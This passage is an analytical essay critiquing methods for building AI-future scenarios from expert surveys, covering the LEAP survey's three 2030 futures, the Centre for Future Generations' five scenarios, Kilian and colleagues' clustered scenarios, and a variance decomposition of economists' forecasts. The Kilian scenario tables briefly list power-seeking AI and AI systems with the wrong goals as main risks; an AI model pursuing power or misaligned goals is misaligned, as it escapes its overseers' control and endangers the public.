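Researchers can also write the scenarios first and ask experts to judge them. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. Each description covers what AI can do reliably and at reasonable cost, whether or not people use it.

In the slow future, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can resolve most customer complaints, write respectable short stories and book a week's family holiday, but it rarely solves difficult research problems in new ways. Robots in some homes can load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid future, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms any human software engineer, independently develops cures for cancer, and does years' worth of research in days or weeks. The moderate future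 lies between them.

Fixed texts make it easy to compare groups and to repeat the question later. Researchers can also ask for forecasts that assume one of the futures, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. But the three futures differ in how far AI has progressed, not in what drove that progress, so expert A and expert B could both choose "rapid" for opposite reasons. An expert who expects AI to be excellent at software engineering but household robots to be useless has to choose the closest text, even though none fits well.

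The question about these futures was also hard to interpret. Experts had to predict what share of the panel would choose each future in 2030 as the best match for the world. On average, they expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow", but the first version of the report presented the 23% as the probability that the world would most closely match the rapid future.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argues that a share of votes is not a probability. In an example adapted from that post, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, so the average share she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. Because the survey scored answers by their squared error, her best answer would be 36% rather than the 23% she believes. Under absolute error,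 it would be 20%.

Few respondents probably did this calculation during a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, and others may have given their own probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of the report, but nobody can tell which question each respondent was answering.

Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about the panel's future votes because researchers can score such forecasts in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". He added that the question separates a stubborn expert's own view from what that expert thinks others will say. titotal agrees that scoring is useful but says one answer can't show both what someone expects from AI and how much they trust the panel. titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each future, then asking separately how the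 panel will vote, and a study of camps should also ask both questions.

Yarrow Bouchard, whom titotal credits with first noticing the problem, also objected that the slow future assumes too much progress. Bouchard put the chance of it happening by the end of 2030 well below 1 in 1,000 and noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. An expert who expected AI to stagnate had no suitable option, and calling such an ambitious future "slow" may have raised people's forecasts.

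A co-author replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The question was not meant to capture extreme outcomes, and more futures would have lengthened an already long survey. Some panellists thought the slow future had already arrived.

Events have since weakened Bouchard's estimate, at least for software. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that by February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time. Those tasks are already longer than the eight-hour jobs in the slow future, although they are tidier than real freelance work. The objection to the set of options still holds. A stagnation scenario would have added one paragraph and shown how many experts considered it likely. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the rapid future would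 arrive, which at least lets people answer with a date after 2030.

### Five scenarios built mainly on judgement

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The European think tank worked on them from August 2024 to April 2025. It chose nine yes-or-no parameters from an initial 25, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It then used its own judgement to discard combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. After grouping the rest into about ten stories, it asked 20 outside experts for feedback, which led to changes such as a new Arms Race ending in which the rivalry continues without open war.

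The Centre for Future Generations excludes four combinations of outcomes, some as contradictions and others for different reasons. The first combines a developer at least a year ahead of everyone else with a narrow US lead over China and no international agreement. This is a contradiction if the developer is American and "narrow" means less than a year. The group also excludes an arms race without AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because it considers this unrealistic. It excludes futures with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse because they matter less for policy, though it says they aren't unlikely. Finally, it excludes futures with neither automated AI research nor a reliable way to align very capable AI, because it considers alignment less urgent in them. Taken literally, this last exclusion probably rules out the group's own Plateau scenario.

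Together, the four exclusions would reduce the 512 combinations to 210. The exclusion about the leading developer would leave 448 on its own, so most of the reduction depends on views about plausibility and relevance that other experts might not share.

Two of the exclusions are also hard to apply because they are described inconsistently. The list of parameters defines a narrow American lead as less than a year, but the explanation of the exclusion defines it as at least a year. For open models, according to the explanation, the group removed futures without large-scale misuse, but the code beside it marks futures in which safeguards against misuse fail. Such slips are easy to make with hundreds of combinations. A second person applying the exclusions from the written definitions alone would probably have caught them.

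The group also used judgement to choose the nine parameters. Only one of the four drivers that divide AI experts, AI doing AI research, is among them. The group left out the supply of chips and data because it considered them too indirect as causes, and rapid adoption because it considered it a consequence. It added estimates of computing power after writing the stories, ranging from growth of 2.5 times a year in Plateau to 3.5 times a year in Take-off. These estimates fit expert A's view that progress and computing power rise together. A scenario for expert B would have to combine stalled computing power with a new method, and neither is among the nine parameters.

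## A full case: four AI scenarios from a 2022 expert survey

In 2022, Kyle Kilian, a graduate student, surveyed people who worked on AI or studied its risks. He and two colleagues at the US National Intelligence University then used morphological analysis and k-means clustering to turn the answers into four scenarios. Their paper, *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), describes the steps from survey to scenarios and gives enough average ratings for readers to check parts of the method by hand. The journal *Futures* published it in August 2023.

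The study combined an expert survey and a consistency check with a cluster analysis that sorted pairs of conditions by their average ratings. Two very different futures can have the same average. Because the analysis didn't sort the experts themselves, the study isn't a model for building scenarios from camps of experts.

### What the respondents rated

The study has fourteen dimensions. Six concern the technology: how capable AI becomes, how fast it improves (the "takeoff"), who has it, what kind of method produces it, what accelerates it, and when it arrives. Three cover competition between countries and companies, the main class of risk, and the main technical risk. The other five cover safety techniques, the first developer, the developer's region, international governance, and companies' own safety standards.

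Each dimension has three or four conditions. On the dimension for the kind of method, for example, advanced AI might come from scaling up current methods, an entirely new approach, or a hybrid of current methods and something extra. Kilian and colleagues usually count 47 conditions and sometimes 42, but their formula for the number of combinations, 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, implies 46, because four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three. Their total of 15,116,544 combinations is correct.

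The researchers looked for respondents at universities, AI companies and organisations concerned with existential risk, and on internet forums about AI safety. They received 79 sets of likelihood ratings and 42 sets of impact ratings. In *AI Alternative Futures*, a post asking for participants, Kilian offered two short anonymous forms, one for each kind of rating. Participants could fill in just one, and nobody could match a person's answers across the two.

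The likelihood form, *Instructions*, gave respondents a five-step scale for rating each condition, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". It defined the steps in two ways. "Very unlikely" meant 5% to 20% near the top of the form and 0% to 10% further down.

Some of the options were also faulty. The form gave "over 40 years" the same explanation as "under 20 years", which was that advanced AI would arrive before 2040. Another option was "compute overhang or bottleneck". An overhang is computing power that suddenly becomes usable, for example because of a better algorithm, while a bottleneck is a shortage, so a rating of "likely" could have meant either one.

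Respondents could look up longer definitions in *Definitions for Conditions*, but these put the boundary between the later two arrival dates at 50 years instead of 40. They also left fast takeoff out of the list of takeoff speeds. In replies to his post, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" and wrote that he was learning a lot about what not to do.

The form also told respondents to assume that AI could reach radically transformative abilities this century and improve itself. It then asked how likely AI was to remain about as capable as it already was. A sceptic could either follow the instruction and hide their doubts, or ignore it and give a forecast that wasn't comparable with the others. Several questions in *Scenario Mapping*, another version of the survey, went further and asked respondents to assume that transformative AI would arrive or already had. Those answers are conditional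 forecasts, and pooling them with unconditional ones would mix different quantities.

### From ratings to clusters

Kilian and colleagues first averaged all the ratings of each condition. These are the averages for three dimensions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of advanced AI | Under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| | 20 to 40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 |
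| | Over 40 years | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Who has it | One laboratory or government programme (centralised) | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| | Leading companies in several countries (multipolar) | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| | Anyone, through open-source software (decentralised) | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Takeoff | Fast (minutes to days) | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| | Moderate and uncontrolled | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| | Moderate and competitive | 0.50 | 0.55 |
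| | Slow (decades) | 0.20 | 0.33 |

"Impact" here seems to mean harm. The worksheet version of the survey, also called *AI Alternative Futures*, asked whether each condition would increase or decrease security, and the conditions that sound most dangerous score highest. International cooperation, which most people would expect to help, scores only 0.13.

The likelihoods that Kilian and colleagues report as percentages can't be probabilities, because they add up to 151% across the three periods and advanced AI can arrive for the first time in only one of them. Dividing each by 1.51 gives 28% for under 20 years, 44% for 20 to 40 years and 28% for over 40 years. The 44% is a much less confident forecast than the paper's 66%, and even these figures are doubtful because the definition of "over 40 years" is faulty.

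Next, the researchers paired conditions and averaged their scores. AGI scored 0.74 for impact and 0.51 for likelihood, and a moderate, competitive takeoff scored 0.50 and 0.55. The pair averages 0.62 for impact and 0.53 for likelihood.

They also report that 1,120 pairs remained after a consistency check. That is more than the method should allow, because 46 conditions form only 981 pairs if each pair takes its conditions from two different dimensions. Including the three conditions from the survey's fifteenth question, about speculative forms of superintelligence, raises the number to 1,119. The most likely explanation is that every possible pair went into the clustering and that the check removed only repeats and pairs from the same dimension.

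Finally, Kilian and colleagues used k-means to sort the pairs into four clusters. They write that the algorithm used two numbers for each pair, its average impact and its average likelihood, and that the clusters ran from the lowest scores to the highest. They then matched conditions to the clusters and wrote a story for each.

### The four scenarios

| | Balancing Act | Accelerating Change | Shadow Intelligent Networks | Emergence |
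|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Slow | Moderate, competitive | Unexpected | Fast |
| Who has it | Anyone | Leading companies | Leading companies | One company or government programme |
| Arrival | After 2062 | 2042 to 2062 | 2042 to 2062 | Before 2042 |
| Competition | Countries turn inward | Companies form monopolies | Companies form monopolies | Arms race |
| Main risk | Misuse, especially cyberattacks | Gradual damage to institutions | AI systems with the wrong goals | System failures and power-seeking AI |
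| Region | US or Europe | The West | The West | Asia |

In *Balancing Act*, globalisation declines after the COVID-19 pandemic, and the large technology companies lose their lead. AI stays about as capable as it was in 2022 while scattered researchers work on a new approach, perhaps using quantum computers. Kilian and colleagues consider this the preferable scenario. They rate its impact as low to moderate and its likelihood as medium to low.

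*Accelerating Change* is the moderate scenario. AI companies take over so many industries that power shifts from governments to corporations, and institutions can't keep up. Progress speeds up because AI systems learn through real or simulated bodies, or from new kinds of data. Respondents rated Western origin, monopolies and structural risks (harm from the way AI changes society) as each more than 60% likely.

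*Shadow Intelligent Networks* draws on Eric Drexler's idea that advanced AI could consist of many specialised services instead of a single general agent. In the scenario, researchers discover that machines communicating across a network can develop general abilities together. Several of its conditions, including a hybrid of current and new methods, have likelihoods above 70%.

This scenario's level of capability, which the paper calls "AI ecology", has a likelihood of 66%. On the likelihood form, respondents rated AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks while each system remains limited to its own domain, but the published definition describes interacting agents that adapt and evolve together. A respondent could easily think the first was likely but not the second. Kilian and colleagues also call this a low-capability scenario, although both definitions include superhuman performance.

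*Emergence* is the scenario closest to the classic fear of a sudden superintelligence. Current methods keep improving in a secret programme until an algorithm makes far better use of the available computers, and AI suddenly surpasses human abilities. Fast takeoff, centralised control and arrival within 20 years all have likelihoods below 50%. Power-seeking AI, the scenario's main technical danger, scored 0.84 for impact and 0.65 for likelihood.

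Kilian and colleagues consider *Emergence* the least likely of the four scenarios. But its conditions have the same average likelihood as those of *Balancing Act*, 0.42, on the three dimensions in the table of averages.

### Scenarios sorted by danger

In all three of those dimensions, *Balancing Act* has the condition with the lowest impact, *Emergence* has the one with the highest, and *Accelerating Change* is in between. Across the ten dimensions for which the text makes the choice clear, *Emergence* has the most harmful condition in nine. Choosing conditions at random would give about three.

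K-means would produce this kind of pattern whether or not the conditions belong together. A fast takeoff and an arms race may well go together, since a government that fears losing a race has reasons to keep its research secret and move quickly. But respondents rated each condition separately and did not judge whether the two go together, so both could end up in the same scenario simply because people found them alarming.

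The published averages contain an example of how this goes wrong. The first pair below combines a fast takeoff with international cooperation. The second combines AI that stays about as capable as in 2022 with a moderate, uncontrolled takeoff.

| Pair | Average impact | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (0.88, 0.45) and cooperation (0.13, 0.37) | 0.505 | 0.41 |
| Low capability (0.41, 0.27) and moderate takeoff (0.60, 0.55) | 0.505 | 0.41 |

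In one of these futures, AI reaches superintelligence within days while governments and companies work together. The other is impossible, because capabilities can't rise rapidly and also stay where they are. A working consistency check would have removed it. But k-means has to put both pairs in the same cluster because their averages are identical. Adding respondents or changing the number of clusters would not prevent this.

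Averaging also makes combinations look more likely than they are. If the ratings were probabilities, a fast takeoff with cooperation could be no more likely than the less likely of the two conditions, which is rated 37%, and its probability would be only 17% if the conditions were independent. The method gives it 41%. The problem grows with every added dimension. If fourteen independent conditions each had a 60% chance, the chance of all fourteen occurring would be less than 0.1%, but their average likelihood would still be 60%.

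### How the camps disappeared

Averaging each condition's ratings also hid any disagreement among the respondents, just as a single median date does. On one of the form's two scales, the midpoints of "unlikely", "even chance" and "likely" are 25.5%, 50.5% and 75.5%, so a panel split evenly between "likely" and "unlikely" gets the same average as one that unanimously answers "even chance". The 0.45 for fast takeoff could therefore mean that most respondents were uncertain or that they were split into two opposing camps.

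Averaging hides which opinions go together as well. Imagine two panels of 40 experts.

| | Fast takeoff | Centralised control |
|---|---|---|
| Panel 1, first 20 experts | Likely | Likely |
| Panel 1, other 20 experts | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Panel 2, first 20 experts | Likely | Unlikely |
| Panel 2, other 20 experts | Unlikely | Likely |

In Panel 1, half the experts expect one laboratory to make a sudden leap, and the other half expect neither a leap nor centralised control. In Panel 2, the experts who expect a leap expect it to happen in many places. The two panels should lead to different scenarios, but every condition averages 50.5% in both, so the method would produce the same clusters from either panel.

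This makes it hard to accept even Convergence Analysis's modest suggestion that the four scenarios might accurately describe clusters of expert forecasts. The respondents may well have formed distinct groups, but the clustering couldn't have found them.

### What the correlations can show

In one analysis, Kilian and colleagues calculated correlations between dimensions to see which answers go together. Some correlations are very high, such as 0.994 between the main class of risk and the main technical risk. The arrival date and the type of developer have a correlation of 0.993, as do competition and the type of developer. The accelerant and international governance are negatively correlated, at −0.9.

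A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a set of cases. Kilian and colleagues don't say what their cases are, although the meaning of a correlation depends heavily on them.

The cases behind the correlations could be individual respondents, but people's answers on a five-step scale almost never produce a correlation as high as 0.99. They could be small groups of respondents, since one of the paper's charts uses averages of ten responses. That would leave about eight cases for likelihood and four for impact. If the cases were the conditions within each dimension, there would often be only three, and three pairs of random numbers give a correlation beyond ±0.99 about 9% of the time. Fourteen dimensions form 91 pairs, so chance could produce around eight such results. If each dimension had only one average impact and one average likelihood, every correlation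 would be exactly +1 or −1, because a straight line always fits two points. The published figures aren't all ±1, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers averaged the likelihoods of the conditions within each dimension before calculating the correlations between dimensions, so those correlations provide little information about the future. Suppose one expert gives the three arrival periods probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and another gives them 5%, 15% and 80%. The two disagree sharply about timing, but the average for both is 33%, as it must be for any three probabilities that add up to 100%. A dimension's average can vary only because respondents' ratings don't add up to 100%, so it measures how readily someone ticks "likely". The correlation of 0.993 between arrival date and developer therefore can't show that an early arrival favours companies over governments.

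Correlations between individual conditions are more promising for finding camps of experts. Kilian and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between a fast takeoff and arrival after more than 40 years. If the cases were respondents, this would mean that people who expect a fast takeoff tend to reject late dates.

Even so, the same experts may give relatively high ratings to two conditions that can't occur together. Suppose optimists give a 50% chance to AGI through scaling by 2042 and a 40% chance to AGI through a new method by then, while pessimists give 20% and 10%. The two ratings are correlated across the panel, although AGI can arrive first in only one of these ways. A researcher who took the correlation as evidence that the conditions are compatible would combine them in one scenario.

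Kilian and colleagues also drew a network of the conditions and used an algorithm that found two communities in it. One includes a fast takeoff, arrival within 20 years, current methods, an arms race and weak governance. The other includes arrival after more than 40 years, new or hybrid methods, cooperation and strong governance.

The communities are the closest the study comes to identifying camps. They could reflect two groups of experts, one expecting a sudden leap from current methods and the other expecting slower progress that needs new methods. The algorithm may instead have only separated harmful conditions from helpful ones, and nobody can tell which without knowing what the correlations were calculated across. Each community also contains conditions that exclude each other, such as fast and moderate takeoff in the first, so each would need more work before it could become a scenario.

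### Exploration instead of prediction

Kilian and colleagues can reasonably answer some of this criticism, because they set out to explore a wide range of futures and find combinations that other writers had neglected, rather than to predict the future. They told respondents on the likelihood form that the survey wasn't a forecast, that the conditions overlapped and that rough assessments were enough. Someone planning for an AI arms race can use *Emergence* without knowing how many experts expect one.

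Morphological analysis usually brings a small group of experts together to judge combinations of conditions. The researchers thought this suited established problems better than AI, where expertise was scarce and opinions differed widely, so they used a survey to collect ratings from a larger and more varied group. The drawback is that experts who rate each condition separately in a survey can't discuss whether two conditions fit together, as they could in a workshop.

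Kilian's earlier post, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, mentions conditional probabilities as another way to combine the ratings and describes plans for follow-up interviews with experts. He said that having only about six months for the project made it hard to revise the survey. The paper also acknowledges a strong Western bias among the respondents and says that the impact questions required a lot of speculation.

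Scenarios meant for exploration still need to be coherent and different from each other. *Accelerating Change* and *Shadow Intelligent Networks* have the same arrival date, region, pattern of competition and distribution of AI among companies. None of the four scenarios includes international cooperation, although respondents considered it more likely than the slow takeoff in *Balancing Act* (0.37 against 0.33). Including cooperation in *Shadow Intelligent Networks* would have made the set more varied with no drawback.

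The defence also doesn't cover the conclusions that Kilian and colleagues draw about what experts believe and why. They take the low likelihoods for a fast takeoff and centralised control as a sign that researchers were finding flaws in the standard arguments about AI risk. A rating of 0.45 from one survey can't show a decline, because the respondents hadn't answered the question before. The survey also had no question about their reasons.

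The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) was more cautious about its own five scenarios and wrote that it wasn't offering a universally replicable method. Most of the statistical objections would matter much less if Kilian and colleagues had presented their four scenarios as stories inspired by a survey. But readers are likely to give scenarios more weight when they come from 15 million combinations, a network analysis and a clustering algorithm.

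### How to find the camps

If the researchers still have the individual responses, they can make much of the repair without a new survey. The 79 sets of likelihood ratings form a table with one row per respondent, which is what cluster analysis of experts requires. They would first leave out "over 40 years" and "compute overhang or bottleneck", or at least repeat the analysis without them, because respondents may have understood those options in opposite ways.

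They would then correct for people who tick "likely" more readily than others. Suppose someone rates three mutually exclusive conditions "very likely", "likely" and "unlikely". With midpoints of 95.5%, 75.5% and 25.5%, the ratings add up to 196.5%. Dividing each by that total gives 49%, 38% and 13%, which can be compared with other people's answers. This prevents the algorithm from grouping people together just because they give high ratings, but it doesn't recover their real probabilities.

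Clustering all 46 columns would give too much weight to governance and safety, which account for much of the survey. The researchers would do better to cluster on the dimensions closest to the causes of progress, which are the kind of method, the accelerant and the takeoff speed. They could then compare arrival dates across the groups. With 79 people, Ward's method would be practical, and the researchers could test the groups against simulated answers with no camps. They could also tell Panel 1 from Panel 2 and start the scenarios from the answers of actual respondents.

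A new survey could also ask respondents directly which conditions belong together. At half a minute each, judging all 981 pairs would take about eight hours. Judging only the 63 pairs among method, accelerant, takeoff speed and arrival date would take about half an hour. Even that may be too long for volunteers, but they could choose one condition from each of the fourteen dimensions in a few minutes.

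Respondents could explain their ratings only in a comment box at the end of the survey, so the researchers couldn't tell why people gave the ratings they did. If each person had briefly explained their arrival date, the researchers could have checked whether the people in a cluster shared a theory or only a forecast. Respondents could also have put a made-up code word on both forms, so that the researchers could match their likelihood and impact ratings without knowing who they were.

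Some camps still wouldn't show up after these changes, because the survey offered no conditions that matched their views. Its question about distribution covers who develops and controls AI, so an economist who expects capable AI to spread slowly through ordinary businesses couldn't express that view. An expert who expects a shortage of computing power to push laboratories towards new methods couldn't either, because the survey put shortage and surplus in the same option.

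## Does the method hold up when experts disagree about drivers?

Even if Kilian and colleagues had found real camps among their respondents, scenarios built from those camps might have predicted no better than the respondents themselves, as Corin Katzke objected in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (Convergence Analysis, 2024).

A commenter replied that clusters can do better than the forecasts when experts disagree about the state of the world but agree on what follows from each state. People who forecast very different dates for AGI might all accept that it is plausible within five to ten years if computing power and scaling trends continue and no new method is needed. They might also accept that AGI could arrive anywhere from about 2040 to 2100 if language models can't be scaled up to it. Researchers could write both scenarios and assign probabilities later. The commenter considers building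 a scenario more like forming a coherent hypothesis than like updating on evidence.

Katzke agreed in principle but doubted that experts agree on enough of the relationships between dimensions, since fourteen dimensions have 91 pairwise relationships. The wording effects that distort ordinary forecasts might also distort conditional ones, although he thought conditional forecasts might be less vulnerable. He wanted data on whether conditional forecasts converge.

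Experts are much less likely to agree about every relationship when there are more drivers. If they had an independent 95% chance of agreeing about each relationship, they would agree about all 91 less than 1% of the time, but about all six relationships among four drivers 74% of the time.

### Disagreeing about conditions or about effects

An expert's overall forecast combines two kinds of belief:

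P(outcome) = Σₛ P(s) × P(outcome | s),

where the conditions s cover every possibility and don't overlap. P(s) is how likely the expert thinks a condition is, and P(outcome | s) is the expert's forecast if that condition holds. Two experts can therefore disagree about conditions, about their effects, or about both.

Two hypothetical pairs of experts forecast whether AGI will arrive by 2035. U and V disagree only about whether computing power will keep growing, while X and Y disagree only about how likely AGI is if it does.

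| Expert | Chance that computing power keeps growing | AGI by 2035 if it grows | AGI by 2035 if it stalls | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| V | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| X | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Y | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |

U's overall forecast is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, and V's is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. X's is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%, and Y's is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. A survey of overall forecasts alone would show the same 30-point gap in both pairs.

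If computing power keeps growing, U and V both move to 60%, which ends their disagreement. X moves to 90% and Y to 30%, so their gap doubles to 60 points. If computing power stalls, everyone moves to 10%. X and Y thought the two conditions equally likely, so they should expect the gap after the news to be 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30 points, the same as before.

A researcher can write a growth scenario and a stall scenario whose content U and V both accept, since they disagree only about how likely each one is. She can't do this for X and Y, because her growth scenario has to specify how much difference computing power makes, and one of them will reject whatever she writes. Averaging X's and Y's forecasts gives 60%, which U and V both believe but neither X nor Y does.

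Most real pairs will disagree about both things at once. The gap between any two experts can be divided as follows:

gap = Σₛ (pₛ − qₛ) × (aₛ + bₛ)/2 + Σₛ (pₛ + qₛ)/2 × (aₛ − bₛ),

where p and q are the two experts' probabilities for each condition, and a and b are their forecasts under it. The first sum is the part due to conditions and the second is the part due to effects. Suppose one expert gives growth a 70% chance and forecasts 80% if it happens, while another gives it 30% and forecasts 40%. Both say 10% if computing power stalls. Their overall forecasts are 59% and 19%, and the 40-point gap is half about conditions (0.4 × 60 − 0.4 × 10 = 20) and half about effects (0.5 × 40 = 20).

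These sums can hide disagreement when differences between forecasts point in opposite directions. Experts A and B from the first section both forecast 50%, and both parts of the gap between them are zero. But A's forecast is 40 points higher than B's if computing power grows and 40 points lower if it stalls, so the two differences cancel. The researcher should compare the forecasts under each condition before adding up the differences.

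The commenter was right that U and V's shared scenarios could be more useful than their headline forecasts. Someone who learns that computing power has kept growing can use the 60% that U and V agree on instead of their headline forecasts of 50% and 20%. But the 60% is still an expert forecast, and U and V may both be wrong, so Katzke's objection applies to the conditional forecasts too.

The commenter's own example also makes agreement look easier than it is. Saying that trends continue and no new method is needed is close to saying that AGI is on its way, so a sceptic can accept the rest without conceding anything. And expert B would reject the claim that AGI takes until 2040 or later if language models don't scale, because B expects a shortage of computing power to push laboratories towards a new method by 2035.

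### Turning disputed effects into disputed conditions

X and Y might agree about effects if the researcher described the future in more detail. Suppose both think that growth in computing power has a 94% chance of leading to AGI by 2035 if AI can run its own experiments, and a 14% chance if it can't. X is 95% confident that AI will be able to run them, so X's overall probability is 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%. Y is 20% confident, so Y's overall probability is 0.2 × 94% + 0.8 × 14% = 30%.

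These are the same forecasts as before, but now the experts disagree only about conditions. The researcher can replace her growth scenario with two, one in which AI runs its own experiments and one in which it doesn't, and both experts will accept the content of each.

The same step helps with A and B. They disagree about what a shortage of computing power would do, but they may well agree that AGI is likely if computing power stalls and a new method arrives anyway. A simply considers that combination improbable. This is another reason to keep combinations that only one camp finds plausible.

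But a researcher can produce agreement about almost anything by adding enough detail to the conditions. If she makes "laboratories announce AGI in 2034" one of them, every expert will forecast AGI by 2035, and the scenario will explain nothing. A useful condition is observable some years before the outcome, and at least some experts can imagine it holding without the outcome happening. Each added dimension also multiplies the number of forecasts she needs, so she can split only the conditions whose effects the experts dispute most.

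### What economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues collected the kind of data Katzke wanted, although they studied AI's effects on the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast US economic growth, employment and inequality, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They also estimated how likely each of these three futures was. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers asked people whose answers were inconsistent to reconsider them.

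The economists disagreed a good deal about the pace of AI. The middle half gave the slow future chances from 17% to 60%. The average across all the economists was 39% for the slow future, 47% for the moderate one and 14% for the rapid one. These are their forecasts of annual growth over the five years to 2030.

| Assumed AI progress | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None (overall forecast) | 2.5% | 2.0% to 3.0% |
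| Slow | 2.0% | 1.5% to 2.2% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 2.2% to 3.0% |
| Rapid | 3.3% | 2.9% to 4.5% |

To find out which disagreement mattered more, Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition, which splits the total spread of the forecasts by source. They first fitted a curve to each expert's low, middle and high forecasts, both overall and for the rapid future. From these they worked out what the expert must believe about the slow and moderate futures combined. For example, someone who expects 2.5% growth overall and 3.5% in the rapid future, and gives that future a 10% chance, must expect (2.5% − 0.1 × 3.5%)/0.9 ≈ 2.4% across the other two.

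Some experts' overall range was too narrow for the chance they gave to rapid progress, so no such belief was possible. Karger and colleagues dropped those forecasts. They report in the main text that this affected 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, but give 6% to 16% in the appendix.

They then pooled the curves and divided the variation into four parts. These are the economists' results for growth to 2030 and for labour force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work) in 2050.

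| Source of variation | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert's own uncertainty about effects | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between experts about effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each expert's own uncertainty about the pace of AI | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between experts about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.2% |

About 98% of the disagreement between experts about growth concerns AI's effects. The AI experts and superforecasters show the same pattern. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree about the economy of 2030 or 2050 mainly because they expect capable AI to have different effects, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will come. They resemble X and Y in the earlier example more than U and V.

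The decomposition can also attribute more of the variation to disagreement about pace than to disagreement about effects. In an invented example from Karger and colleagues, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2.0% if it doesn't. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Disagreement about pace accounts for 11% of the total variation in this example, and disagreement about effects accounts for 3%.

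The part of the variance in growth forecasts due to disagreement about pace is the variance of the experts' probabilities for rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the difference that rapid progress makes to average growth. That difference is 5.4 percentage points in the invented example but only about one point for the real economists. An economist who raised the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 20% would therefore add about 0.1 points to a growth forecast. People who think AI will change growth so little can disagree strongly about the pace of AI and still give nearly the same forecast.

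### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compares published forecasts of AI's economic impact. According to Karger and colleagues, he concluded that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over how quickly businesses will adopt it or how well it can replace human work.

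Both conclusions could be right about the forecasts they describe. People who publish a forecast choose their own assumptions about AI, and these can differ enormously. The economist Daron Acemoglu considered the tasks AI could soon do profitably and estimated that it would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models in which AI automates both production and research, so that growth keeps accelerating. Acemoglu might expect much faster growth if he assumed AI could do what it does in those models.

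Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same three futures, which removes this kind of difference. They acknowledge that even their rapid future may fall short of what the boldest people in the AI industry expect. They also suspect that the historical charts in the survey may have pulled forecasts towards the past. That would make the economic forecasts for the three futures more alike and so reduce the measured importance of pace.

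Another reason to think the 0.3% is too low is that the decomposition treats the slow and moderate futures as one. An economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress therefore count as agreeing about pace, and any difference between their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about effects. About two thirds of the economists' disagreement about effects on growth (10.5 of the 16.1 percentage points) falls within this combined future. Karger and colleagues' abstract is therefore a little misleading when it describes the result as disagreement about the effects of highly capable AI.

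A rough calculation suggests that the main finding holds. If an economist raises the probability of slow progress from 17% to 60% and lowers that of moderate progress by the same amount, their growth forecast falls by about 0.43 × 0.6 = 0.26 percentage points. Among forecasts that assume the same future, the middle half spans 0.7 points for slow progress and 0.8 for moderate progress. Disagreement about the pace of progress therefore seems to affect growth forecasts much less than disagreement about its effects.

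The results for 2050 are less secure because the three futures describe AI only up to the end of 2030. Two economists who assume the same AI in 2030 can imagine very different AI in 2045. For labour force participation, disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 12% of the variation in 2030 and 40% in 2050, but some of that increase may reflect disagreement about how fast AI improves between those years.

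Each future also combines several abilities, from research to household robots. Karger and colleagues point out that two people can both assume rapid progress but picture AI systems with different abilities. They consider this a minor problem because the respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

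The study is a strong argument against writing a single "rapid AI" economic scenario with one growth rate. Economists who assign the same probability to rapid AI progress still disagree about how fast firms will adopt AI, whether new jobs will replace lost ones and how governments will respond. If a researcher makes the speed of adoption a separate dimension, she may find that many of them agree about the effects of fast adoption and disagree only about whether to expect it.

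### What this leaves open about the drivers of progress

The study doesn't show whether experts agree about what drives AI progress, because its three futures don't specify the drivers. Economists who disagree about how capable AI affects growth might still agree about how computing power affects capability, and the reverse might be true of AI researchers.

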